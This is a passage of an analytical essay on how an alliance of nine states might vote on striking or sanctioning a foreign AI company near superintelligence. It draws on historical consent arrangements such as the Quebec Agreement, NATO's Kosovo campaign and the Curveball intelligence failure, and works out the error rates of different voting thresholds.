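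The comparison is weaker where the project's value lies in things that bombs do not destroy. Iraq kept its scientists after 1981 and used them to pursue another route to a bomb. An AI company would keep its researchers too, and could also keep its code and saved models by copying them to another country in advance. Spreading the work across several sites would further limit the damage. If a company trains on four equal sites and loses one, a run with six months left takes about eight, assuming the other three can carry on. A company with only one site would have to stop the run until it found another.

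A company months from superintelligence would also leave less time to consult allies than Iraq did. Most estimates put Iraq years from a bomb, and Israel let more than seven months pass between its vote and its raid, so there was time to consult. But a short delay matters more when the deadline is close. By the formula above, a project with six months to go that worked twice as fast after a halt would still finish later if the halt lasted more than three months. Even doubling its speed would be hard, since a company in a race is probably not drifting as Iraq's scientists were. An attack is more likely to provoke a bigger effort from the company's government, which might take over the project and give it a national budget.

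Outsiders could see that the Osirak reactor was not yet running when it was bombed. An AI project has no such visible threshold, so alliance members would not know when their last chance to strike was. Iraq and Iran both became harder to inspect after they were bombed in 1981 and 2025, so if a first strike came too early or missed a second site, the members would know less when they voted on the next one.

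## How allies have shared decisions to use force

States have promised one another a say in the use of force before, and people still disagree about what such promises achieve. Some think shared consent paralyses an alliance, while others think it restrains the boldest member. Sceptics think it does neither, since a state that has the weapons and has decided to use them will do so and tell its allies afterwards. Israel's raid on Osirak supports the sceptics, but the cases below are more mixed.

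### The British veto on the atomic bomb

The closest precedent for a joint AI project is the Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed on 19 August 1943. The United States and Britain pooled their scientists to build a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb, and each got a veto over its use. They promised never to use the bomb against each other and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent" (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*).

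The United States asked for Britain's consent before using the atomic bomb on Japan. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's military representative in Washington, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side of the bomb project, briefly discussed the proper form for giving consent. Churchill initialled the text on 1 July, and Wilson delivered it at the Pentagon on 4 July. The process took about nine weeks (Hymans, *Britain and Hiroshima*, 2009). The minutes of the Combined Policy Committee (1945), the joint body that oversaw the project, cover it in a few lines. Britain set no conditions and named no targets, so its consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further city the Americans might have chosen.

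Historians disagree about how real the choice was. Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought that Britain was too weak to do more than approve, and that it hoped to win atomic cooperation after the war by being agreeable. Others, such as Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, think Churchill wanted the bomb for its effect on the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that Churchill did not understand what he was approving. In 1941 he had said he was "quite content with the existing explosives". He did not begin to describe the bomb as changing the balance of power until 22 July 1945, 18 days after Britain had consented, when he received the full report of the first test.

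Very few people in Britain took part in the decision to use the atomic bomb. Churchill refused to inform the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff, and wrote "What can they do about it?" beside one of Anderson's requests to tell more people. Anderson, Lord Cherwell (the science adviser) and Lord Halifax (the ambassador in Washington) all had reservations about using the bomb without more diplomacy first. Halifax went to the American secretary of war on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill less than two weeks before Hiroshima, had known nothing about the weapon. A treaty that requires a member's consent should therefore specify who gives it, because nine leaders could each approve a strike without telling their cabinets, and the alliance would then have the judgement of only nine people.

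Hymans finds it hard to imagine Britain vetoing something the United States was determined to do. By July 1945 both countries had been at war with Japan for more than three years and the bomb was almost ready. President Truman later claimed, in a passage quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note*, that the final decision on where and when to use it "was up to me". Britain might have had some influence in 1944, when American plans were less settled and Anderson and his colleagues wanted to raise the bomb's use and later control with Washington. If an AI alliance asks for its members' consent only when a strike is ready to launch, they too would have a veto that is hard to use.

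### How the veto ended

The US Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were appalled that it let another country stop the United States from using its own bomb. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Robert Lovett, a senior State Department official, told them that November that the clause came partly from a British fear of suffering the reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. The alliance member on the tenth state's border would want a veto for the same reason.

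Britain needed American money under the Marshall Plan, and Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term aid if the negotiations failed. On 7 January 1948 Britain, the United States and Canada replaced the wartime agreements, and the consent clause lapsed. Two weeks later Lovett told Congress that all the "embarrassing political provisions" had gone (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948). The British negotiators had instructions not to ship any of their uranium stockpile, but they conceded most of it, along with two years of production from the Belgian Congo.

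Britain's veto lasted less than four and a half years. It was useful to Britain while the Americans wanted British scientists and goodwill, but Britain could not keep it once the Americans had the bomb and Britain needed a loan. The smaller members of a joint AI project should expect similar pressure to give up a veto if their contribution matters less after the first powerful system exists. Ratification would help, because a legislature that has approved a partner's veto is less likely to treat it as a scandal later.

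Attlee tried to recover some influence in December 1950, after Truman had seemed to tell reporters that he might use the bomb in the Korean War. According to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950), Truman told Attlee on 7 December that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, but Truman said no, because if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down did not make it better.

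The next day Lovett reminded Truman how much the senators had disliked the old clause, and in their public statement the two leaders said only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed. American officials then asked the British to delete from their minutes the American promise to consult Britain about nuclear war. The British deleted it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own.

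### NATO's consensus rule

NATO's members make decisions without voting, by consulting until they reach one that all of them can accept, and this applies in every committee (NATO 2023). The rule is a custom. In a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Michel (2024) points out that the alliance's founding treaty requires unanimous agreement only for inviting new members.

When governments need time to settle their positions, the secretary general can circulate a proposal with a deadline. It passes unless a member objects in writing, which diplomats call breaking silence. If a member does object, the proposal normally goes back to a committee. The Congressional Research Service (2003) stresses that under this procedure a government can let a war go ahead without voting for it. This can decide whether the government survives at home, since ministers can truthfully tell voters that their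 country never voted for the bombing.

How quickly allies reach consensus depends mostly on how far they already agree. Within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO declared them an attack on all its members. In February 2003, France, Germany and Belgium blocked plans to defend Turkey in case of a war with Iraq for several days. After Germany and Belgium gave way, the other members bypassed France's objection by moving the decision to a committee on which France had no seat.

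That dispute led some American senators to propose abolishing the consensus rule. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, replied that no member, including the United States, would let the alliance decide on defence commitments without its agreement. The Atlantic Council's *NATO’s decision process has an Achilles’ heel* has since called for majority voting, so that one member cannot paralyse the alliance on Russia's behalf. Michel thinks there is no realistic alternative to consensus. Powell's argument is hard to answer, because the United States would gain most from majority voting but is also the member least willing to be outvoted.

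### Bombing by consensus in Kosovo

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The UN Security Council had condemned the violence but not authorized force, and Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution that did. Peters, Johnson and colleagues (2001) found in *Operation Allied Force* that many European allies were deeply uncomfortable with the legal basis, whereas the United States thought the NATO treaty was enough. All 19 members nevertheless let the operation go ahead.

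NATO's members agreed to the Kosovo air strikes in stages. According to GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a review by the US Congress's auditors, defence ministers approved a first formal warning of air strikes on 24 September 1998. On 30 January 1999 the members authorized Javier Solana, the secretary general, to order strikes when he judged it right. He gave the order on 23 March, after peace talks in France had failed, and the bombing began the next day. The members used much of the six months between the warning and the bombing for diplomacy they wanted to try anyway. Because they had already delegated the final step, Solana did not need another round of consent when the talks collapsed.

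Michel cites polls in which 95% of Greeks opposed the intervention in Kosovo. The Greek government did not formally object to it, but took no part in the combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* lists five other members that sent no aircraft: Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Iceland and Luxembourg. Hungary still lent its airfields, although it probably had more to fear than most members. GAO describes a new member, evidently Hungary, that worried Yugoslavia would take revenge on its ethnic kin across the border.

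To get everyone's agreement, the allies began with a small operation. They approved about 50 targets, none of them in central Belgrade, and expected to hit them within two days. They also announced that they would not send ground troops, an issue over which a party in one member's coalition government had threatened to leave. The bombing lasted 78 days. Some senior American officials told GAO they doubted that it would have started if certain members had known it would take nearly three months. Those governments had in effect consented to a smaller and shorter campaign, and by the time they knew this, stopping would have given Yugoslavia a victory.

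Members also reviewed individual targets, mainly to limit civilian deaths. Of 778 fixed targets that the commanding general had approved, 495, or about 64%, also needed approval from someone more senior. A review often added two weeks, and more than 150 targets were still waiting when the war ended. Planners who wanted to shut down an oil refinery got permission to strike only some of the targets they had submitted there, so the refinery kept partly running.

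In NATO's Kosovo campaign, the governments that supplied forces had the most direct control. The British minister Lord Gilbert said in a written answer in Hansard (1999) that NATO's supreme commander chose the targets under delegated authority, but that each nation had to satisfy itself that any attack by its own forces was legitimate. British lawyers examined every target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Assumptions Fall in Kosovo*. Governments that hosted the aircraft also had a say.

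Several American officers believed that all this made the campaign two or three times as long as necessary. Some thought the slow start also increased the total damage, because Yugoslav forces had time to adjust and the allies then had to bomb more. GAO took these views largely from commanders who had wanted a heavier attack from the first night. Nobody can know whether their plan would have worked, and it might have split the alliance. Peters and colleagues conclude that alliance politics both slowed the operation and made it possible.

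During NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, the United States supplied 700 of the 1,055 aircraft. It withheld some information from its allies for fear of leaks and issued separate orders for its stealth aircraft. On 7 May an American stealth bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target because it thought the building was a Yugoslav military supply office. Allied reviewers had little chance to notice the mistake, though they might have missed it anyway. A member of an AI alliance would be most tempted to exclude its partners from this kind of operation, which relies on secret weapons and one country's intelligence.

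### A vote on a decision already made: Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and a small group of advisers spent most of a week choosing between an air strike and a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine. Kennedy announced the quarantine on television on 22 October. The Organization of American States met the next day to consider whether to support it.

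The Rio Treaty of 1947, the Americas' defence pact, let two thirds of its members order collective measures, but no member had to use force without its consent. In October 1962, nineteen states voted for the resolution on Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Uruguay, whose delegate had been without instructions, added its vote a day later. Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on the part about armed force. The quarantine of Cuba took effect on 24 October, and Argentina, Venezuela and the Dominican Republic later contributed ships.

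Formally, a qualified majority approved the operation in a single day, but Kennedy had already committed himself publicly and would probably have gone ahead even if he had lost the vote. He still waited for the vote before signing the order, and his lawyers based their case on it rather than on self-defence, although Article 53 of the UN Charter made that case doubtful. Latin American governments were also much more likely to endorse a blockade than a surprise air raid, which probably helped the advisers who favoured the blockade. A vote may therefore affect what the strongest member proposes even if it cannot stop that member from acting.

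During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the European allies did not vote on the American response, though they expected the Soviet Union to retaliate against West Berlin. When Dean Acheson brought photographs of the Soviet missile sites to Paris, President de Gaulle asked whether he had come to consult or to inform. Acheson said he had come to inform, and de Gaulle gave his support. Turkey, which hosted American missiles near the Soviet border, had even less say. Without first asking the Turkish government, President Kennedy secretly promised Moscow that he would remove them.

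### Bases and airspace: Libya, 1986

By 1948 Britain had lost its veto over American use of the atomic bomb, but American bombers still used British airfields. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that the two governments would decide jointly on any use of those bases in an emergency. Margaret Thatcher's government had to make such a decision in April 1986, after a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed American soldiers and the United States blamed Libya.

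President Reagan asked on 8 April to launch bombers from England. Thatcher first replied with questions about the targets and the legal justification, but within days she agreed, on the understanding that the United States would act in self-defence and choose targets connected with terrorism. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their territory, so the crews flew round Spain and through the Strait of Gibraltar, which added more than a thousand miles each way. They attacked on the night of 14 April together with planes from two aircraft carriers.

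The refusals made the raid longer and more dangerous but didn't prevent it. Even a British refusal might only have made it smaller, because the carriers were already in the Mediterranean. A host's consent matters more when the attacker has fewer other options. An alliance member with longer-range bombers and missiles has to ask fewer hosts, and it doesn't need a host's runway to launch a cyberattack.

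Libya retaliated against countries it could reach, including Italy, which had opposed the raid. It fired two missiles at the Italian island of Lampedusa, which had an American navigation station, but they fell into the sea. Kidnappers in Lebanon killed two British hostages and one American.

### A refusal to take part: Syria, 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed American officials photographs of a nearly finished nuclear reactor in eastern Syria. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American analysts were sure it was a reactor but much less sure that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. In July Bush declined and suggested exposing the reactor and putting diplomatic pressure on Syria instead. Olmert told him Israel could not accept this.

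Israel's security cabinet approved a strike in early September, with one abstention, and left the timing to three ministers. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian reactor that night. Bush wrote in his memoirs that Olmert had not asked for his approval and that he had not given it. Syria did not retaliate, a choice the Israeli and American governments made easier by keeping quiet about the strike for months.

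About five months of consultation had ended without agreement, yet the allies did not quarrel. Bush had refused to bomb Syria but had never claimed a right to stop Israel from doing so. An alliance treaty should distinguish between refusing to join a strike and forbidding it. If six of the nine members decline to join, another that wants to go ahead will naturally read this as permission to act alone, unless the treaty forbids any strike that fails a vote.

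### Who had to consent in practice

No attack can happen unless a state with the means is willing to carry it out. Beyond that, the consent that governments actually sought had little to do with who would suffer if things went wrong:

| Target | Attacker | Hosts of bases and routes | Legislatures | Allies exposed to retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1945 | United States | None needed | Had no vote | None in particular |
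| Cuba, 1962 | United States, with a few neighbours' ships | None needed | Leaders of Congress heard two hours before the speech | West Berlin and Turkey had no say |
| Libya, 1986 | United States | Britain agreed, France and Spain refused | Leaders of Congress heard with the bombers in the air | Britain agreed, Italy objected |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | Thirteen NATO members | Italy, Hungary and others agreed | Germany's parliament approved, the US House tied | Hungary joined the consensus |
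| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Israeli jets crossed Turkish airspace without permission | Had no vote | None in particular |

Legislatures have occasionally stopped an operation that allied governments wanted. In March 2003 the United States hoped to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey into northern Iraq. The Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 members abstained, which left the motion three votes short of the required majority. The Americans invaded without a northern front. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against joining an attack on Syria over its use of chemical weapons. President Obama then decided to ask Congress for approval, and the attack never took place.

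These votes came before any fighting, but the US House of Representatives voted on the air campaign against Yugoslavia five weeks after it began. The House split 213 to 213, and the bombing continued. A legislature's consent can also be weaker when its members are about to be replaced. German law requires a parliamentary majority for operations like Kosovo, and the outgoing Bundestag gave its approval in October 1998, almost three weeks after voters had elected a new parliament. Several members of an AI alliance would have similar laws, and Hungary's, as Michel notes, requires a two-thirds majority. These parliaments would have to approve a strike if their countries' forces took part, but covert sabotage would probably not come before them at all.

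In the nine-member case, geography might give the member on the tenth state's border more influence than its vote does. If the shortest route to the data centre crosses its territory, it can make the mission harder by closing its airspace, as France and Spain did. It can also refuse to host the radar stations and rescue teams that the attacker would want nearby. A member far from the tenth state lacks this leverage, even if its banks or embassies would be easy targets for retaliation.

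### Entrapment and abandonment

Allies worry about two opposite dangers, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder analysed in the 1980s. Entrapment is being dragged into a war over an ally's interests that one does not fully share. Abandonment is finding that an ally will not help when one needs it. Reducing one danger usually increases the other. A government that promises firm support is less likely to lose its ally, but the ally may then take bigger risks. If the government holds back to avoid this, the ally may conclude that it is on its own.

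Britain wanted a veto in 1943 partly because it feared entrapment. The 2003 dispute over Turkey involved fears of both abandonment and entrapment. Turkey wanted proof that NATO would defend it, while France, Germany and Belgium thought that planning its defence would help commit them to a war in Iraq that they opposed. Olmert faced a mild form of abandonment in 2007 and responded by acting alone.

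The member that wants to bomb the data centre fears abandonment. It believes the other eight would rather let a company build superintelligence than risk a confrontation. A right to act alone would relieve that fear, but it could then draw the others into a war at any moment. If all nine must consent, the eight are safer from entrapment, but the alarmed member is more likely to leave the alliance or ignore it. The member on the border has reason to fear both entrapment and abandonment, because its partners might start a war it does not want and then decide that defending it is too dangerous.

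The alliance could partly separate the two problems if its members promised to defend one another against retaliation for any strike they had approved, and withdrew that protection from a member that struck without approval. A member planning a strike would then have a reason to seek approval. But the tenth state chooses where to retaliate, and it might hit the border member after a strike that the border member had opposed, so only the attacker should lose protection.

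This arrangement would work best on a member that expects to need its allies afterwards. A government that mainly fears foreign domination probably expects to need them, because it will still have to live next to the tenth state, but a government that expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill its whole population does not.

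## How often each voting rule would err

An alliance deciding whether to stop an outside project can raise a false alarm and attack a company that was building nothing dangerous, or it can miss a threat and leave a dangerous company alone. With the same intelligence reports, a voting rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. People who mainly fear an uncontrolled superintelligence want as few missed threats as possible, because nobody could correct that mistake afterwards, while people who mainly fear a war between nuclear powers want few false alarms. We can calculate how much each rule trades one mistake for the other, but not which mistake is worse.

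### Nine independent judgements

Suppose each of the nine members judges the company in the tenth state for itself. If the company is harmless, each member has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If it is dangerous, each has an 80% chance of recognizing this. Suppose also that the members' errors are independent, meaning that one member's error makes another's no more likely, and that each member votes as it judges. If each of *n* members votes for action with probability *x*, the chance that exactly *j* of them do so is

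C(*n*, *j*) · *x*ʲ · (1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*. Adding this up for every *j* from *k* to *n* gives the chance of at least *k* votes. For a harmless company, *x* is 0.1. The chance of no votes for action is then 38.7%, of one vote 38.7% and of two votes 17.2%, which leaves 5.3% for three or more. A scare in the table below is an occasion when a harmless project looks suspicious enough for the members to vote on it.

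| Votes needed | False alarm in one scare | At least one false alarm in ten scares | Real threats acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 61% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Three of nine | 5.3% | 42% | 99.97% |
| Five of nine | 0.09% | 0.9% | 98% |
| Six of nine | 0.006% | 0.06% | 91% |
| All nine | One in a billion | One in 100 million | 13% |

Requiring three votes instead of one prevents most false alarms and misses hardly any more threats. Raising the requirement from six to nine would do much more harm than good, because the alliance would miss most real threats in order to prevent false alarms that already happen only once in about 16,000 scares.

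The three-vote rule, which is close to the 30% trigger for remote off-switches, has a 5.3% chance of a false alarm in any one scare. Over ten separate scares, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 1 − 0.947¹⁰, or about 42%. An alliance that lasts for years could easily have ten scares, since companies have reason to tell investors that they are close to superintelligence.

Strict rules catch more real threats if members can vote again on fresh evidence. Over three independent rounds of voting, a unanimity rule would have a 35% chance of catching a real threat at least once, which is still poor. The 80% figure may also be too high, because outsiders can see so little of AI research. If each member recognized a real threat only half the time, a rule requiring six votes would catch 25% of threats, a rule requiring five would catch 50%, and a rule requiring three would catch 91%.

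The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose one suspected project in five is really dangerous, so harmless ones are four times as common. Raising the requirement from five votes to six prevents a false alarm in 0.083% of harmless cases and misses an extra 6.6% of real threats. The sixth vote is therefore worth requiring only if a false alarm is more than about 20 times as bad as a missed threat. The same calculation for other rules gives these ranges:

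| Harm of a false alarm, relative to a missed threat | Votes that minimize expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0.04% to 1.5% | Three of nine |
| 1.5% to 55% | Four of nine |
| 55% to 20 times | Five of nine |
| 20 to 720 times | Six of nine |
| More than 930,000 times | All nine |

A mistaken embargo reduces trade only until the members lift it, so three or four votes might be enough. A mistaken strike could start a war, which would justify requiring a majority or, if the tenth state has nuclear weapons and the members mainly fear losing influence, perhaps two thirds. Hardly anyone who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously could think a false alarm is 930,000 times worse than missing a real threat. These figures support a moderate threshold, but they depend on nine members judging independently, which allies rarely do.

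### When the members share a source

If all nine members rely on the same informant, they will all vote the same way, so the number of votes required makes no difference. If the informant wrongly reports 10% of harmless companies as dangerous and recognizes 80% of real threats, every rule in the table produces false alarms and catches threats at those same rates.

Something similar happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The WMD Commission, appointed by President Bush, found in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies' claims about biological weapons came largely from one Iraqi exile, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story of mobile weapons plants.

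*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) traces how Curveball's story spread. He told it to German intelligence after arriving in Munich in 1999, and the Germans passed it to the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which passed it to the CIA. Only one American official had met him, and that official had doubts. In February 2003 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated the account. Three agencies had the report, but they had not checked it independently. The WMD Commission found that the CIA's daily briefings gave an impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Curveball influenced assessments even on matters where he claimed no inside knowledge.

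The doubts about Curveball were passed on less reliably than his claims. The Germans refused to certify the information or let the CIA question him. The president of their intelligence service wrote to George Tenet, the CIA's director, who says he never saw the letter. An alliance could make the same mistake if the member that runs a source shares the source's reports but puts its own doubts about them in a separate cable.

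Better evidence was available from UN inspectors. *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that they had worked inside Iraq for four months in 2002 and 2003, and that officials in Washington and London ignored much of what the inspectors learned. For an AI alliance, inspecting the data centre could therefore be worth more than several extra votes based on the original report.

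Countries that share sources can still reach different conclusions. The NATO Association of Canada's *An Intelligence Success*, by Alan Barnes, describes how Canadian analysts judged Iraq largely correctly from much the same intelligence as the Americans. Many American analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his weapons programmes as fast as he could, so they took missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The Canadians, who were under less political pressure, thought he might have suspended the programmes and that missing evidence could mean there was nothing to find. Barnes directed the Canadian unit's Middle East division at the time, so he had reason to think well of its work, but its partially released assessments support his account.

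Canada's experience suggests that independent analysts can be useful even without independent sources, but it also shows why members may hesitate to disagree. Some Canadian officials wanted assessments closer to the American view to protect the relationship, and after Canada refused to join the invasion, the United States sharply reduced the intelligence on Iraq it shared with Canada for several months. Forethought's design for a joint project has nine founders, including Canada, the other four countries in that intelligence partnership, and Germany, which supplied Curveball's story. Those six countries make up two thirds of the founders, and they could agree because they had all read versions of the same report.

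AI could make members' errors more similar still. In September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an American intelligence report that spring had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, as summarized by Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

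Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept, that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction is many steps away from one boarding, but the warning was wrong. If nine governments gave different sets of intercepts to the same AI model, they could all make the same mistake. Checking the original evidence stopped the operation, which a vote on the finished report might not have done.

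In most alliances, members' judgments would be neither fully independent nor all based on a single source. Suppose that members unknowingly rely on one source in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. Majority rule then produces false alarms 5.04% of the time and unanimity 5.00%, so requiring the four extra votes prevents almost no false alarms. It also means catching only 47% of threats, compared with 89% under majority rule.

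A unanimous vote can then be weaker evidence than a divided one. In this half-and-half case, if the members start with a 20% chance that a project is dangerous, a nine-to-nil vote raises it to about 70%, while a five-to-four vote raises it to about 95%, because the split shows that the members were not all repeating one report. *When Consensus Acquits* makes a similar argument about courts whose judges may have been captured. In standard theory, each additional vote to convict is further evidence of guilt, but when capture is possible, unanimity is suspicious. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, as one that acquitted when all the judges voted to convict. An alliance need not copy that rule, but it should check how many sources the members relied on before counting nine votes as nine independent judgements.

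### The unilateralist's curse

The first row of the error table is an example of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when any one of several people can start something that affects them all, it goes ahead more often than it should, even if everyone wants only the common good.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. In an alliance where any member may strike, the most alarmed member corresponds to the highest bidder. If nine members' estimates of the danger are scattered around the truth in a bell curve, the highest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The problem gets worse as the alliance admits more members, unless it also changes the rule.

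Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages acting alone. The EA Forum lists three ways to follow it: a group decision procedure (such as a vote), deliberation before acting, and a norm of deferring to the others. Deliberation lets members find errors in one another's evidence but makes their judgements less independent, so it would help if they wrote down their first assessments before meeting.

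A lone alarmed member has a strong reason to defer to the others when all are equally well informed. Suppose one member is alarmed and the other eight, judging independently, are not. With the figures above, an alarm is eight times as likely if the company is dangerous, but each of the eight reassuring reports is 4.5 times as likely if it is harmless. Together the nine reports favour a harmless company by about 21,000 to 1. This calculation fails if the alarmed member has an agent inside the company and the others have only satellite pictures. That member should share its evidence if it can, although doing so may expose the agent.

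*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that lone action often helps and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support conformity. This is a serious objection to the principle as a general guide to life, but it is much less persuasive for air strikes, because a government cannot undo a strike on the wrong building, while a mistaken dissident can usually stop or change course.

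A veto creates the opposite problem, because the least alarmed member is likely to underestimate the danger. So in the table, the alliance would act on only 13% of real threats under unanimity, even though each member alone would recognize 80%.

### Voting against one's own judgement

The table also assumes that members vote according to what their own analysts believe. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that rational jurors might not vote according to their own view of the evidence, and that requiring a unanimous verdict could then lead juries to convict more innocent people than majority rule would.

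Their reasoning also applies to a vote on a strike. Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the outcome only if the other eight have all voted yes. A member with a reassuring report can therefore reason that, whenever its vote matters, eight partners have seen a danger it missed. It concludes that they are probably right and votes yes. But if the others have reasoned the same way, their votes are much weaker evidence of danger than it assumed.

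The outcome is a balance in which members with reassuring reports sometimes vote yes. Let *v* be the probability that they do. Each member then votes yes with probability 0.1 + 0.9*v* if the company is harmless and 0.8 + 0.2*v* if it is dangerous. Suppose again that one suspected project in five is dangerous, and that both mistakes are equally bad. A member with a reassuring report is undecided when

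((0.8 + 0.2*v*) / (0.1 + 0.9*v*))⁸ = 4 × 4.5 = 18

The 4 appears because harmless projects are four times as common as dangerous ones, and the 4.5 because a reassuring report is 4.5 times as likely if the project is harmless. The solution is a *v* of about 0.60. Unanimity then produces false alarms 1.8% of the time, instead of once in a billion scares, and catches only 47% of real threats. Majority rule does better, producing false alarms 0.09% of the time and catching 98% of real threats, because with these figures its members do best by voting as they judge.

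Several of these assumptions fit an alliance badly. The model assumes that jurors do not talk before they vote, that they agree on how bad each mistake would be, and that any verdict short of unanimous conviction is an acquittal. Allies would talk for weeks, disagree about which mistake was worse, and be able to vote again. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* replies to Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding mistrials and communication between jurors. Under suitable conditions, jurors then vote honestly and unanimity protects the innocent. A failed vote in an alliance resembles a mistrial, so Coughlan's model is probably closer to the nine-member case.

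Communication doesn't entirely remove the problem. In Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen says that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. A small government may also defer to larger ones for much the same reason as the strategic juror. Some Canadian officials asked why they should trust their own tiny unit over the vast American intelligence agencies, but their unit was right. Even if an alliance gives all nine members a veto to catch errors, several may vote yes because they assume someone else has checked.

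### When members have different stakes

Members who agree completely about the facts may still vote differently. Each can apply the earlier test, that a strike is worth it only if *psH* exceeds *C*, with its own figure for *C*, the expected harm from striking. Suppose every member puts the chance that the project is dangerous (*p*) at 0.2, the share of the harm a strike would remove (*s*) at 0.5 and the harm itself (*H*) at 100, so that each expects a benefit of 10:

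| Member | Expected benefit | Expected harm from striking | Vote | Lowest *p* at which it would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the tenth state | 10 | 5 | Yes | 10% |
| On the tenth state's border | 10 | 20 | No | 40% |

The neighbour refuses because it expects the missiles to hit it. Better intelligence might change its vote, but only by raising the estimated chance of a real threat above 40%, while the distant member would act at anything above 10%. The members agree about the evidence, so they could argue over it for weeks without finding an error.

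If the other eight members are all far away, the alliance expects a total benefit of 90 and a total harm of 60. The strike would be worthwhile overall, but a neighbour with a veto would block it. The other eight could cover the neighbour's net loss of 10 by each giving it help worth 1.25, such as air defences or a promise to pay for rebuilding, and still gain from the strike. If the neighbour instead expected a harm of 60, the total harm would be 100, more than the total benefit, but the strike would still pass a majority vote by eight to one. Neither rule reliably picks the best choice for the group, because votes don't show how much each member expects to gain or lose.

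Compensation works only for losses that money or equipment can make up for, and the neighbour has reason to exaggerate its losses. A vote on the facts, held before the vote on action, would at least stop the members from mistaking the neighbour's fear of retaliation for doubt about the intelligence. It would also show how much the neighbour's agreement to a strike means. A distant member may vote for a strike even if it thinks the company is probably harmless, but the neighbour would do so only if it believed the chance of a real threat was at least 40%.
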